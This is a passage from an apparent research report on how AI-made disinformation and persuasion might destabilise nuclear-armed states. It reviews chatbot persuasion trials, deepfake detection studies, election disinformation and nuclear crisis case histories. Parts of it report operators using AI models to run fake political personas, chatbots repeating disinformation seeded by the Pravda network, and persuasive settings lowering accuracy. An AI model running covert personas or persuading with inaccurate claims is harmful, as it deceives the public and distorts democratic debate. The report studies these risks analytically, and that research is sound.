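On 8 January, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi asked Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, what would stop an unstable president from launching nuclear weapons. Milley then went over the launch procedure with officers at the Pentagon's command centre. Woodward and Costa describe him as making sure that nobody would act without involving him. Milley testified that he was not trying to insert himself into the chain of command, which does not include the chairman.

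An adviser who could block a launch might prevent a disaster, but he would also take over a decision that belongs to the elected president. Foreign governments would then have to guess whose threats and promises counted. Myrick and Wang found that rivals hardly reacted to the Capitol attack, but this does not show whether Milley's call helped, and the intelligence about China's fears remains secret. Of the six cases, this one most resembles the slow information route, because false claims helped to disrupt a transfer of power, although those claims did not depend on AI.

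In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of the Wagner mercenary company, turned his fighters against Russia's defence ministry. They took over a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, shot down several aircraft and drove to within about 200 kilometres of Moscow. Prigozhin called off the mutiny about a day later, after the president of Belarus brokered a deal.

Accounts differ on whether nuclear weapons were ever in danger. Kyrylo Budanov, then Ukraine's military intelligence chief, told Reuters that some Wagner fighters had reached the nuclear storage base Voronezh-45, hoping to take small Soviet-era devices, but had found the doors closed. Reuters could trace their vehicles only to within about 100 kilometres of the base. The US government said it had no indication that nuclear weapons had been at risk. Budanov had an interest in making Russia look careless, and the devices may not have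 existed. Sokov reports that General Igor Valynkin, who headed the directorate responsible for Russia's warheads, said in 2001 that the directorate had eliminated all its portable warheads. Even so, the mutineers met little resistance from regular troops on the road to Moscow, which is worrying if the security of a nuclear store depends on its guards' loyalty.

### Locks, storage and officers

In 1960 an American congressional committee found that the only protection against the theft or misuse of US nuclear weapons in Europe was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The United States then developed permissive action links, locks that prevent a warhead from being armed until someone enters a code. However, Sokolski and Tertrais report that about half of the American weapons in Europe still had old four-digit combination locks in the early 1980s. Until 1998, British crews armed one type of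 bomb by turning a bicycle-lock key.

Code locks are most useful against thieves and mutineers. They also made it harder for Ukraine to use the warheads on its territory, but they would not have stopped the Soviet plotters, who had seized the official means of giving the order. Storing warheads apart from missiles can slow such plotters, because more units have to cooperate before a missile is ready. But in a crisis the army must move the warheads by road or rail, which makes them easier to steal and may alarm a rival.

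Restraint by individual officers also helped. Thiry did not keep the bomb for his old colleague, and Beg did not use the plane crash to take power. But officers can also change sides. In February 1992, about half of the officers in one bomber division in Ukraine swore allegiance to the new state, while the rest had yet to choose.

### How much six cases can show

None of the six cases ended in nuclear use, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If each had carried a one in ten chance of nuclear use, there would still have been a 53 per cent chance (0.9⁶) of getting through all six. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, six cases without nuclear use rule out only an average risk above about 39 per cent per case. The record is also subject to survivorship bias, because a large enough nuclear war would have left nobody to study it.

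The causes of these cases included a colonial war, a struggle over Mao's authority, the break-up of a state and a mercenary's feud with a ministry. None began with job losses from automation. In most of them, the immediate danger came from generals, ministers or armed men who had worked for the state, rather than from angry crowds. To create a similar danger, unemployment would probably have to split the army or the leadership, which is harder than causing mass protest.

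Near misses may be both exaggerated and under-reported. In 1997 the retired general Alexander Lebed alleged that Russia could account for only 48 of 132 portable nuclear devices, but the official who had led the search said in 2004 that the records and the weapons matched. In *“On the brink”—really?*, Tertrais (2017) reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and argued that prudence, more than luck, prevented disaster. That may be true of the incidents that became public, but governments have good reason to hide the others. Even half a century after the 1961 episode in France, Tertrais found no details of it in the available presidential archives.

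## Experiments and field studies on AI persuasion and disinformation

The slow information route works only if people see AI-made content, believe it and act differently as a result. Researchers have counted how much of this content is produced and run large experiments on belief. They know much less about how many people see it in daily life, and even less about what those people do afterwards.

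### Chatbots as persuaders

In the largest experiments, a chatbot argues with participants by text. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, covering 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Talking with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, shifted opinions by about 10 points, while reading a 200-word message the model had written shifted them by about 7. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

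The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to include many facts. Tailoring the argument to each person added less than half a point on average. Extra training helped more and made one small open model at least as persuasive as a standard version of GPT-4o. A propagandist could run such a model privately, without an account that an AI company might close.

The most persuasive settings also tended to be the least accurate. When told to rely on facts, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. But a model told to invent information was no more persuasive than one told to use real facts. The errors therefore look like a by-product of making many claims, and an accurate chatbot might persuade about as well as one that invents information.

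*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by a second team with several of the same members, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. It analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The debaters included four world champions and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows shifts in points, relative to people who chatted with an AI about something non-political.

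| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt their partner had lied had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

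In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked with the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked with professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more.

Most of these effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. The effect on donations had also disappeared. The slow information route requires distrust to build up over years, and a single conversation had little lasting effect. Repeated conversations might have more, but the researchers did not test this.

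Elections are a harder test, because voters usually have firmer views about candidates than about policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The American experiment had 2,306 participants, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* Trump supporters who talked with a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved almost 4 points towards her, and Harris supporters moved more than 2 points towards Donald Trump, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* The shifts in Canada and Poland averaged about 10 points. Roughly a third of the effect remained after more than a month. Nature Asia (2025) urges caution about real campaigns because participants knew the AI would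 try to persuade them. Targets of a covert campaign would not have that warning, so they might be less guarded, but they would also have less reason to keep talking.

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found that written AI arguments also changed Americans' attitudes, even on polarised subjects such as a ban on assault weapons. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. This result agrees with the British experiments on tailoring but conflicts with them on conversation.

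### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

The same technique can correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A version of GPT-4 then argued against the theory over three rounds. Their belief in it fell by about 20 per cent on average and had not recovered two months later. Refuting a specific claim may have a more lasting effect than arguing about policy, though the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

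Costello and other colleagues reported in 2026 that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories. So whether AI conversations spread or reduce false beliefs depends largely on who instructs the model.

How persuasive a model is depends partly on whether people trust it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that when ChatGPT argued for the consensus among economists, it was less persuasive to people who thought it was politically biased. In a bitterly divided country, such suspicion could limit the effect of AI propaganda, but it could also stop people from accepting corrections from AI.

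### Attention in a trial and in daily life

Researchers can pay people to listen, whereas a propagandist has to find a willing audience. Participants in the 2026 experiments received about £12 an hour, and their conversations about policy typically lasted 14 minutes. Money was not the only reason people kept talking, since participants in the 2025 experiments could leave with their full fee after two exchanges but averaged seven. But they had already chosen to take part in a study, and few people scrolling through their phones would give a stranger's political argument that much time.

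If a covert campaign got one adult in a hundred to hold such a conversation, and the conversation worked as well as it did in the 2026 trials, the shift in average opinion across the country would be 0.13 points at first and 0.02 points several months later. That could matter in an extremely close election, but it is much too small to amount to a collapse of trust.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) argue that people must first receive a message and then accept it, and that chatbots so far are better at getting messages accepted than at getting them received. After two survey experiments and a simulation of a real campaign, they concluded that traditional campaigning was still much easier to scale up. They judged that chatbots did not yet pose a substantial persuasion threat to democratic societies, but expected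 the risk to grow as more people used them.

Hundreds of millions of people talk to popular chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in the 2026 paper that the companies supplying these chatbots could influence public debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A government that controlled such a company could do the same without creating fake accounts.

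### Spotting fake videos

AI-made videos take less of the viewer's time than a conversation and have become hard to tell from real footage. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed people real and AI-made clips of a single person speaking, such as an official at a podium. Viewers recognised 76.0 per cent of the real clips and 52.6 per cent of the fakes, compared with 74.5 and 69.8 per cent of the fakes in two other recent collections. The clips lasted five seconds and had no sound, so viewers could not judge the voice or whether the words were plausible.

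Software was not much help in detecting fake clips. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors, and the best rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

In *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (2024), Diel, Lalgi and colleagues pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found that people detected deepfakes at about chance level. Accuracy depends on the kind of video, however. In Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian's *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (2026), 200 people judged phone videos of everyday activities with 78 per cent accuracy, compared with 54 per cent for AI detectors.

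Average scores also understate what a determined forger could do, because a forger can make many fakes and publish only the best. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), 633 of 16,038 AI-made videos of crisis events were judged real by all five people who checked them. That is about 4 per cent, so someone who made a hundred such videos could expect about four to fool a small panel. Current detectors also struggled with the 633. But a video that looks real does not necessarily change anyone's mind. Viewers may dislike the source, wait for other reports, or already believe the message.

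### Elections since 2024

In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the Democratic primary, which Biden won easily. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute later counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in that year's British general election, and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around major elections in 2024. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 uses of AI in elections and found no intent to deceive in half of them.

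These counts cover only content that someone noticed, and video generators have improved since. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake television bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63 per cent of the vote, so the fake did not decide the election, but nobody knows how many people it dissuaded from voting.

Romania had a much more serious disruption. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single figures, came first in the opening round of the presidential election with about 23 per cent of the vote. Declassified intelligence documents described a coordinated TikTok campaign that used paid influencers and about 25,000 accounts, many of which had suddenly become active shortly before the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December. Georgescu's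 supporters protested in large numbers, and officials later barred him from the new election, which the centrist Nicușor Dan won in May 2025.

The documents are evidence that content was produced, and Georgescu's videos plainly reached many people. The documents do not establish how many votes the campaign changed, since he also appealed to voters who were angry with the established parties. The allegations mainly concerned accounts and influencers, not AI-made content. Even so, the case bears more directly on political instability than anything the trials measured. The court's decision immediately caused the constitutional crisis, and it rested on a judgement that the campaign had been manipulated. A government that expects AI propaganda might cancel an election for the same reason, whether or not the propaganda worked.

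### Influence operations and seeded chatbots

AI companies sometimes disclose covert campaigns they find among their own users. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five operations, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that used its models to write posts and comments. OpenAI rated none of them above 2 on a six-level scale of reach, where 2 meant activity on several platforms but no spread into real communities. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operation that used its model Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas. The operation also used Claude to decide when the accounts should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their content went viral.

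Companies can report only the operations they catch, and the most skilled operators may be the hardest to find. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports from 2026 that political campaigns and covert operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with members of the public. The persuasion trials used the same method, but their participants were paid to stay in the conversation, and members of the public are not.

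Some propagandists write mainly for machines. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, published millions of articles in 2024 but attracted few human readers. In 2025 NewsGuard, which rates news sources, tested ten chatbots with false claims the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated them a third of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). In their study, 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent mentioned the network, usually with a warning. They think chatbots cite such sites mainly when better sources have published little on a subject. If so, the problem could be worst in the first hours after an unexpected border clash. Neither test measured how many ordinary users saw the false answers or believed them.

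Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, warn of a more advanced kind of operation. A swarm is a large group of AI-run personas that coordinate with each other and can pass as real users. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* describes the main danger as false consensus. People may change their views, or keep quiet, because they think most others disagree with them. This would avoid part of the attention problem, since a person can notice what everyone seems to think without reading any one argument closely. The *Science* article warns about what such systems could do, but does not measure how a swarm changed people's beliefs or behaviour. One defence it proposes is for platforms to look for statistically unlikely agreement.

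### Whether supply was ever the problem

The best-known sceptical argument came before most of these studies. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued that people who want false content can already find more than they could read, so making it cheaper to produce will not greatly increase how much they consume. A small group of active users, often strong partisans with little trust in institutions, consumes most of it, while most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets. Reliable content is so much more common that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news before people consumed more misinformation than reliable news. They also noted that propagandists often need only cropped pictures or real footage taken out of context.

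Their argument about personalisation has held up well, since tailoring added so little in the later trials. They also expected AI persuasion to have small effects, like political advertising, and set aside chatbots that talk to people individually as speculative, but that argument has not held up well. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that modern models shifted political attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did in two survey experiments. David Rand, a senior author of both the 2025 British trials and the voter study, told Scientific American that the results count against the common view that political opinions are extremely hard to change.

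The argument about exposure is harder to judge. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) restate it for newer AI systems in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*. They expect most people to keep consuming little political news, and AI to reinforce existing habits more than it transforms them. The disclosed operations had little reach, which fits this view. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Columbia SIPA Institute of Global Politics, 2026) describes AI-made content as common on most social media sites but leaves its significance to future research. A rise in output therefore does not refute the sceptics. They would be wrong if people began to rely on chatbots for political information and those chatbots misled them, because the false content would then reach as many people as a broadcaster does.

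Politicians and broadcasters still have the largest audiences, as Trump did when he falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. In *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay therefore advise people to worry more about humans than about AI systems. But in an earlier paper with Mercier, they acknowledged relying mostly on evidence from rich democracies with competitive media. Most people in nuclear-armed states, including everyone in China, India, Pakistan and Russia, live outside such democracies.

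### Doubting real evidence

Easy forgery can also make people doubt genuine recordings. In the test by Shykula and colleagues, viewers wrongly called 24 per cent of the real clips fake. If one clip in a hundred were fake and people judged at the same rates in daily life, about 98 per cent of the clips they called fake would be real. People would probably be less suspicious outside a test, but public warnings about deepfakes could make them more suspicious. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* cites an eight-country survey in which 84 per cent of people were worried about the use of AI to create fake content.

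Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed 2,005 British people versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The deepfake left more of them uncertain than deceived, and those left uncertain trusted news on social media less. This is some of the most direct evidence for the first part of the slow information route, although the experiment measured trust only immediately afterwards.

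A politician can exploit doubt about what is real by calling true evidence fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested this in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, who learned of a politician's scandal and then of the politician's claim that the story was misinformation. The claim won back some support when the scandal was reported in text but had little effect when people saw it on video. The experiments predate the wide availability of convincing AI video, so video may now offer less protection against such claims.

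Politicians did not need AI to make such denials. As Simon, Altay and Mercier note, Trump questioned the authenticity of a damaging recording of himself in 2017. In August 2024 he claimed that AI had created a photograph of a large crowd at a Harris rally, though thousands of people had attended. The sceptics think the success of these claims depends less on the technology than on whether people already trust the speaker. That seems right for a politician's own supporters, but better fakes could matter more for people who have no strong loyalty and cannot tell what is real.

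In Gabon, doubts about a video came just before an attempted coup. President Ali Bongo had been abroad for months after a stroke when he appeared in a New Year's address at the end of 2018. Opponents suggested the video was a deepfake, but forensic analysts found no good evidence that it was. A week later soldiers seized the national radio station and cited the address as a sign that he was unfit to rule. Loyal forces defeated them within hours. The rumour may have encouraged the plotters, but Bongo was ill, and they might have acted anyway.

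### From opinions to unrest

The persuasion trials measured views on policies, ratings of candidates and gifts of up to £1. Hackenburg and colleagues cite related work in which AI persuaded people to sign petitions and donate money. In that work, the fact-heavy conversations that best change opinions were less effective at getting people to act. Joining a riot or helping to overturn an election is far riskier than signing a petition, and no trial could ethically test whether AI can persuade people to do either.

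History provides better evidence that propaganda can cause violence. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) compared Rwandan villages that could receive a radio station calling for the killing of Tutsi in 1994 with villages where hills blocked the signal. It estimated that the broadcasts accounted for about a tenth of participation in the genocide. But unlike an anonymous network of AI accounts, the station had powerful backers and operated in a country already at war, where militias were there to organise the killing.

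False information contributed to riots in Britain, a stable nuclear-armed state. After a teenager murdered three girls in Southport in July 2024, social media users spread a false name for the killer and claimed he was a Muslim asylum seeker. Riots followed in towns across England and continued for days after a judge allowed the media to publish his real identity. Police arrested more than 1,000 people, and the disorder ended after about a week without ever threatening the government. The rumour did not need AI to spread, and anger about the murders and immigration might have caused riots even without the rumour.

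The sceptics' finding that misinformation reaches a small minority is less reassuring about riots than about elections. An election depends on millions of voters, but a few thousand people can burn buildings or storm a parliament, and angry partisans who distrust institutions are the most likely to do so. But these people already have plenty of false stories to choose from, so AI would add to the risk only if it made them better organised or more willing to act, and researchers have not shown that it does either.

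AI persuasion might make an autocratic government more secure. China requires public chatbots to reflect official values, so the systems its citizens use are more likely to defend the Communist Party than to undermine it. That would make mass unrest less likely. AI persuasion could also help the leadership prepare the public for a confrontation over Taiwan, or win support for a compromise that nationalists would otherwise oppose.

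## Case reports of false information in nuclear crises

The crisis information route depends on how a few leaders react to a false report within hours. Persuasion trials can't test that, so the best evidence comes from real crises. In no known case has a fake caused nuclear use, and in only a few has a leader acted on one.

Most records of what leaders believed and ordered are secret, so accounts of these crises rely on public statements, memoirs and leaks. Researchers also tend to pick the alarming cases. Suppose forgeries circulate in 200 crises and leaders react to them in four. If researchers write up those four and four others, half of the published cases include a reaction, although the true rate is 2 per cent. Secrecy has the opposite effect because it hides some reactions, as it hides some nuclear near misses.

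### Two hoaxes and a false alarm

On 28 November 2008, while gunmen from a Pakistani militant group were still attacking Mumbai, Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, took a call from a man who said he was India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee. The caller threatened war. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported about a week later that the call was a hoax and that Pakistan had put its air force on highest alert for nearly 24 hours. The US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, phoned Mukherjee, who denied making the call. Dawn later identified the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant held in a Pakistani prison.

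The hoax call to Pakistan after the 2008 Mumbai attack is the clearest case of a false message changing military orders in a nuclear-armed state, though it did not involve AI. The call was plausible because the attack was real and Pakistan's leaders already feared a threat from India. Voice cloning would make such a call easier today.

In December 2016 a website invented a threat by Israel's defence minister to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. The story named Moshe Ya'alon, who had left the post months earlier. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, believed it and reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry replied that the story was false. Neither country is known to have changed its forces' orders.

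In January 2018, a false missile alert frightened people across Hawaii. The state's emergency agency sent the alert to phones across the islands and said it was not a drill. The employee who sent it during an exercise later said he had thought the attack was real. The US military, which has its own sensors, confirmed within minutes that there was no missile, but the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction.

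### Russia's "dirty bomb" claims

According to Antelava, in *Russia’s disinformation dirty bomb and spy dramas in the Arctic*, the state-run Russian news site RIA Novosti claimed on 23 October 2022 that Ukraine was preparing to set off a dirty bomb, citing what it called credible sources in various countries. A dirty bomb uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material and cannot produce a nuclear explosion.

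The accusation had circulated earlier. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Russian Misinformation About Ukrainian Radiological Weapons Capabilities and Intentions* describes a Russian newspaper article from before the invasion that treated Ukraine's request for protective clothing and gloves as proof of a planned disaster. DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022) documented that pro-Kremlin Telegram channels misrepresented comments by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in May 2022 to support the same accusation. In October, Russia's most senior officials took up the claim.

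Lachlan MacKenzie of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, reconstructs what followed in CSIS's *Six Days in October*.

| Date | What Russian officials did | Response abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Defence minister Sergei Shoigu phoned his US, British, French and Turkish counterparts | The United States, Britain and France jointly called the claim false |
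| 24 October | The chief of the general staff phoned his US and British counterparts; a general said Russian forces were preparing for radioactive conditions | NATO's secretary general warned of a possible false-flag attack |
| 26 October | President Putin repeated the claim and oversaw an annual nuclear exercise; Shoigu phoned India and China | India's defence minister told Shoigu that neither side should use nuclear or radiological weapons |
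| 27 October | Putin repeated the claim but said nuclear use in Ukraine made no political or military sense | The US defence secretary warned of a very significant response to nuclear use |
| 28 October | A diplomat at the United Nations issued the last explicit warning | |

Western governments did not believe Russia's claim that Ukraine was building a dirty bomb. The Washington Times (2022) reported that a senior US military official told reporters on 24 October that Ukraine was not building one and that the Pentagon monitored the matter daily. Western governments worried that Russia might be planning to use a nuclear weapon, or to stage an attack and blame Ukraine. When asked on 25 October whether this was a false-flag operation, President Biden said he didn't know. The false claim raised fears of nuclear war even though these governments did not believe it, so better detection of fakes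 would not have helped much.

CSIS lists five possible motives. Russia may have been preparing to use a nuclear weapon, making a veiled threat, frightening its own people into supporting the war, or distracting attention from other activity. Its leaders may also have sincerely believed that Ukraine was building the bomb. MacKenzie thinks the evidence fits preparation and sincere belief better than a veiled threat, because Russia made no clear demands and American officials saw no unusual movements of its nuclear forces. But the lack of observed movements also counts against preparation, at least if American intelligence would have noticed them.

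Polina Sinovets reaches a firmer conclusion in *At the brink*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in March 2026. According to Drollette, she argues that Putin spread the claims to justify in advance possibly using a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller weapon meant for the battlefield. She thinks he wanted to intimidate Ukraine and its allies so that 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops could retreat safely across the Dnipro. In *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, October 23*, Clark (2022) similarly judged on the first day that Russia probably wanted to extract concessions from Ukraine and intimidate NATO.

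Sinovets's reading explains the timing of the claims, which came just as the retreat was beginning. It explains less well why they stopped on 28 October, when many of the troops were still on the exposed bank and Russia was not to finish withdrawing until the second week of November. Putin may have received a private assurance or decided that the threat had already worked, but there is no public evidence of either. CSIS's open list of motives is better supported, though less useful to a government deciding what to do.

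The two accounts also differ on AI. According to Drollette, Sinovets says Putin used deepfakes to promote the allegations, while CSIS does not mention any. The best-known false evidence was a real photograph, which Russia's foreign ministry published as a picture of bags of supposed radioactive material. Slovenia's government replied that its own waste agency had taken the photograph in 2010 and that the bags held smoke detectors. Even if deepfakes also circulated, the claim alarmed Western leaders because Shoigu made it himself.

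The United States responded almost entirely with statements and private diplomacy. MacKenzie approves of this restraint. If Russia's leaders really feared an attack, American bomber patrols or a nuclear alert could have seemed to confirm it. In *War* (2024), Bob Woodward reports that the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, had warned Shoigu by phone on 21 October that nuclear use would end the limits Washington had set on its role in Ukraine. US officials also encouraged India and China to oppose nuclear use publicly. The officials later said that this helped to deter Putin, though they could not know that without knowing what he would otherwise have done.

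At Ukraine's invitation, IAEA inspectors visited the sites Russia had named and reported on 3 November that they had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. By then Russia's warnings had ended. Russia still made similar accusations later. In February 2026 a Russian intelligence service accused France and Britain of considering transferring nuclear weapons to Ukraine, which all three governments denied, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Concocts Fresh Ukrainian Bomb Claims* (2026).

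A false report caused a shorter scare on 15 November 2022, when a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. The Associated Press, citing a US intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, a NATO member. Poland raised the readiness of some military units. Within hours Biden said the missile's path made it unlikely that it had come from Russia, and NATO concluded that it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile. That night a Russian prankster posing as President Emmanuel Macron of France spoke with Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, for several minutes.

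### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. *Digital Aftershocks* (Agarwal, 2025) reports that AI-made photographs and deepfakes about the attack soon spread on social media. India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir on 7 May, and Pakistan claimed to have shot down Indian aircraft.

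Ordinary users and partisan influencers produced much of the false content that followed. Bellingcat's *India-Pakistan Conflict* (2025) reports that a deepfake of 8 May showed President Trump threatening to "destroy Pakistan". Another deepfake altered a briefing by Pakistan's military spokesman so that he seemed to admit that Pakistan had lost two aircraft, and several Indian news outlets treated it as genuine. Much of the material did not need AI. For example, people presented video-game footage as evidence of military victories, according to CSOH's *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (2025), which also found coordinated campaigns on both sides. Some Indian pro-government influencers openly called their work "electronic warfare". ISD's *Missiles and misinformation* (2025) reports that false claims about the fighting reached millions of people on X.

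Major Indian television channels made some of the most extreme claims, reporting that Karachi had been destroyed, that Pakistan's army chief was under arrest and that its prime minister had surrendered. Global Voices' *Fake visuals, defamed civilians, and fabricated wars* (2026) cites a Washington Post investigation that traced the arrest story partly to a WhatsApp message a journalist had received from India's state broadcaster. The message makes it harder to separate public rumour from official deception, but it does not show that the Indian government planned the story.

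Officials also spread doubtful information openly. Pakistan's information minister announced on 8 May that Indian military posts on the Kashmir front line had raised white flags, and Pakistan released a video to support him. Indian social media users responded with pictures from a different video to suggest that he was lying (Global Voices, *Guns gags and trolls*, 2025). Asif, the defence minister who had believed the invented Israeli threat in 2016, told CNN that the evidence for the downed Indian aircraft was all over social media. His evidence was poor, but India later acknowledged that it had lost aircraft.

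Pakistan's leaders had little reason to believe the most dramatic Indian stories, since they could see that Karachi had not been destroyed and knew that they had not surrendered. The stories could have had more effect on India's government, by making its public expect total victory. After the ceasefire on 10 May, Indian nationalists abused the foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, and his family so heavily online that he restricted access to his X account. The government kept to the ceasefire anyway. In terms of the bargaining model, false news may have made it politically harder to stop fighting, but not by enough to change the decision.

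South Asian Voices, an online journal on the region's security, argues that fake news is especially destabilising between India and Pakistan because the two countries have long mistrusted each other and their recent crises have escalated quickly. In one of these crises, they moved in four days from strikes on alleged militant camps to strikes on each other's air bases. But both governments were responding to real deaths and missiles, and no public record shows that fake news led either to order an attack.

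The most worrying nuclear signal came from official sources. On 10 May 2025, Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons. Defence Minister Khawaja Asif then said no such meeting had taken place or was scheduled. Foreign governments could have taken the first statement as a nuclear warning and the second as a retreat, or seen both as signs of confusion.

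American officials phoned leaders on both sides, and the two armies' directors of military operations spoke on their direct line that afternoon and agreed to stop firing. Trump took credit for the ceasefire, while India insists that the two countries settled it between themselves. On either account, the direct line let the officers agree on a time without relying on news reports.

### AI fakes in the 2026 war with Iran

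The United States went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so a mistake could not have started a nuclear exchange between the two countries. However, AI-made content reached the president of a nuclear-armed state during the fighting.

On 14 March, Iran's military claimed to have "neutralized" the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln. Videos showed a carrier in flames. Two days later, Trump said he had phoned a general to ask about the ship because it seemed to be burning down, and the general had told him that nobody had fired a bullet at it. News' *Trump claims videos of burning USS ship, Middle East buildings are AI-generated* (2026) also quotes him as calling this "my first glimpse of AI". By his own account, a fake left the president unsure whether the enemy had set fire to the carrier until he called the general.

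His story warrants some caution because he told it while accusing Iran of faking its successes. The general's reported answer also conflicts with an earlier US military statement, mentioned by the Russian news site 72news, that Iranian missiles had missed the carrier, though the ship was not on fire in either version.

The case also illustrates the opposite error, dismissing genuine reports as fake. Trump said that footage of burning buildings in Israel, Qatar and Saudi Arabia was all AI and that the buildings had not been hit. According to Willis (2026), in *Trump drops ‘absolutely sickening’ AI troop video*, CBS News reported in November that Iran had struck at least 31 US military and diplomatic sites during the war. That total covers many months and does not show that Iran hit the buildings Trump named. But there was real damage as well as fake footage, and a leader who makes this error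 may underestimate the enemy.

On 30 August Trump posted an AI-made video of explosions and wrote that Kharg Island, which handled about 90 per cent of Iran's oil exports before the war, was "being blown to smithereens". American forces had attacked a different island, Larak. The Defense Department corrected the post the next day. Vice-President JD Vance suggested that Trump was sending Iran a message about what might happen. Truthout's *Trump Shares AI Video* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether Trump thought the video, or the attack, was real.

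Iranian officers could check the state of Kharg Island for themselves, but not whether the post announced an imminent attack. Iranian media reported strikes on US bases in Jordan but described them as a response to the attack on Larak, so there is no evidence that the video influenced the strikes. The post still did some damage by making the next announcement from the same account harder to interpret.

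These first-hand accounts do not fully support AI Frontiers' claim that deepfakes have already misled leaders of nuclear powers. In March Trump was briefly unsure and asked someone who knew. In August he may have been misled or may have been making a threat. Neither incident is known to have changed an order to American forces.

Fakes can also keep circulating after the events they refer to. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found that in September people were sharing a video of a burning American carrier as evidence of a new Iranian attack, although the video had been online since at least March. Anyone who had checked the ship's condition in March would have had to check it again.

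### Public alarm and military orders

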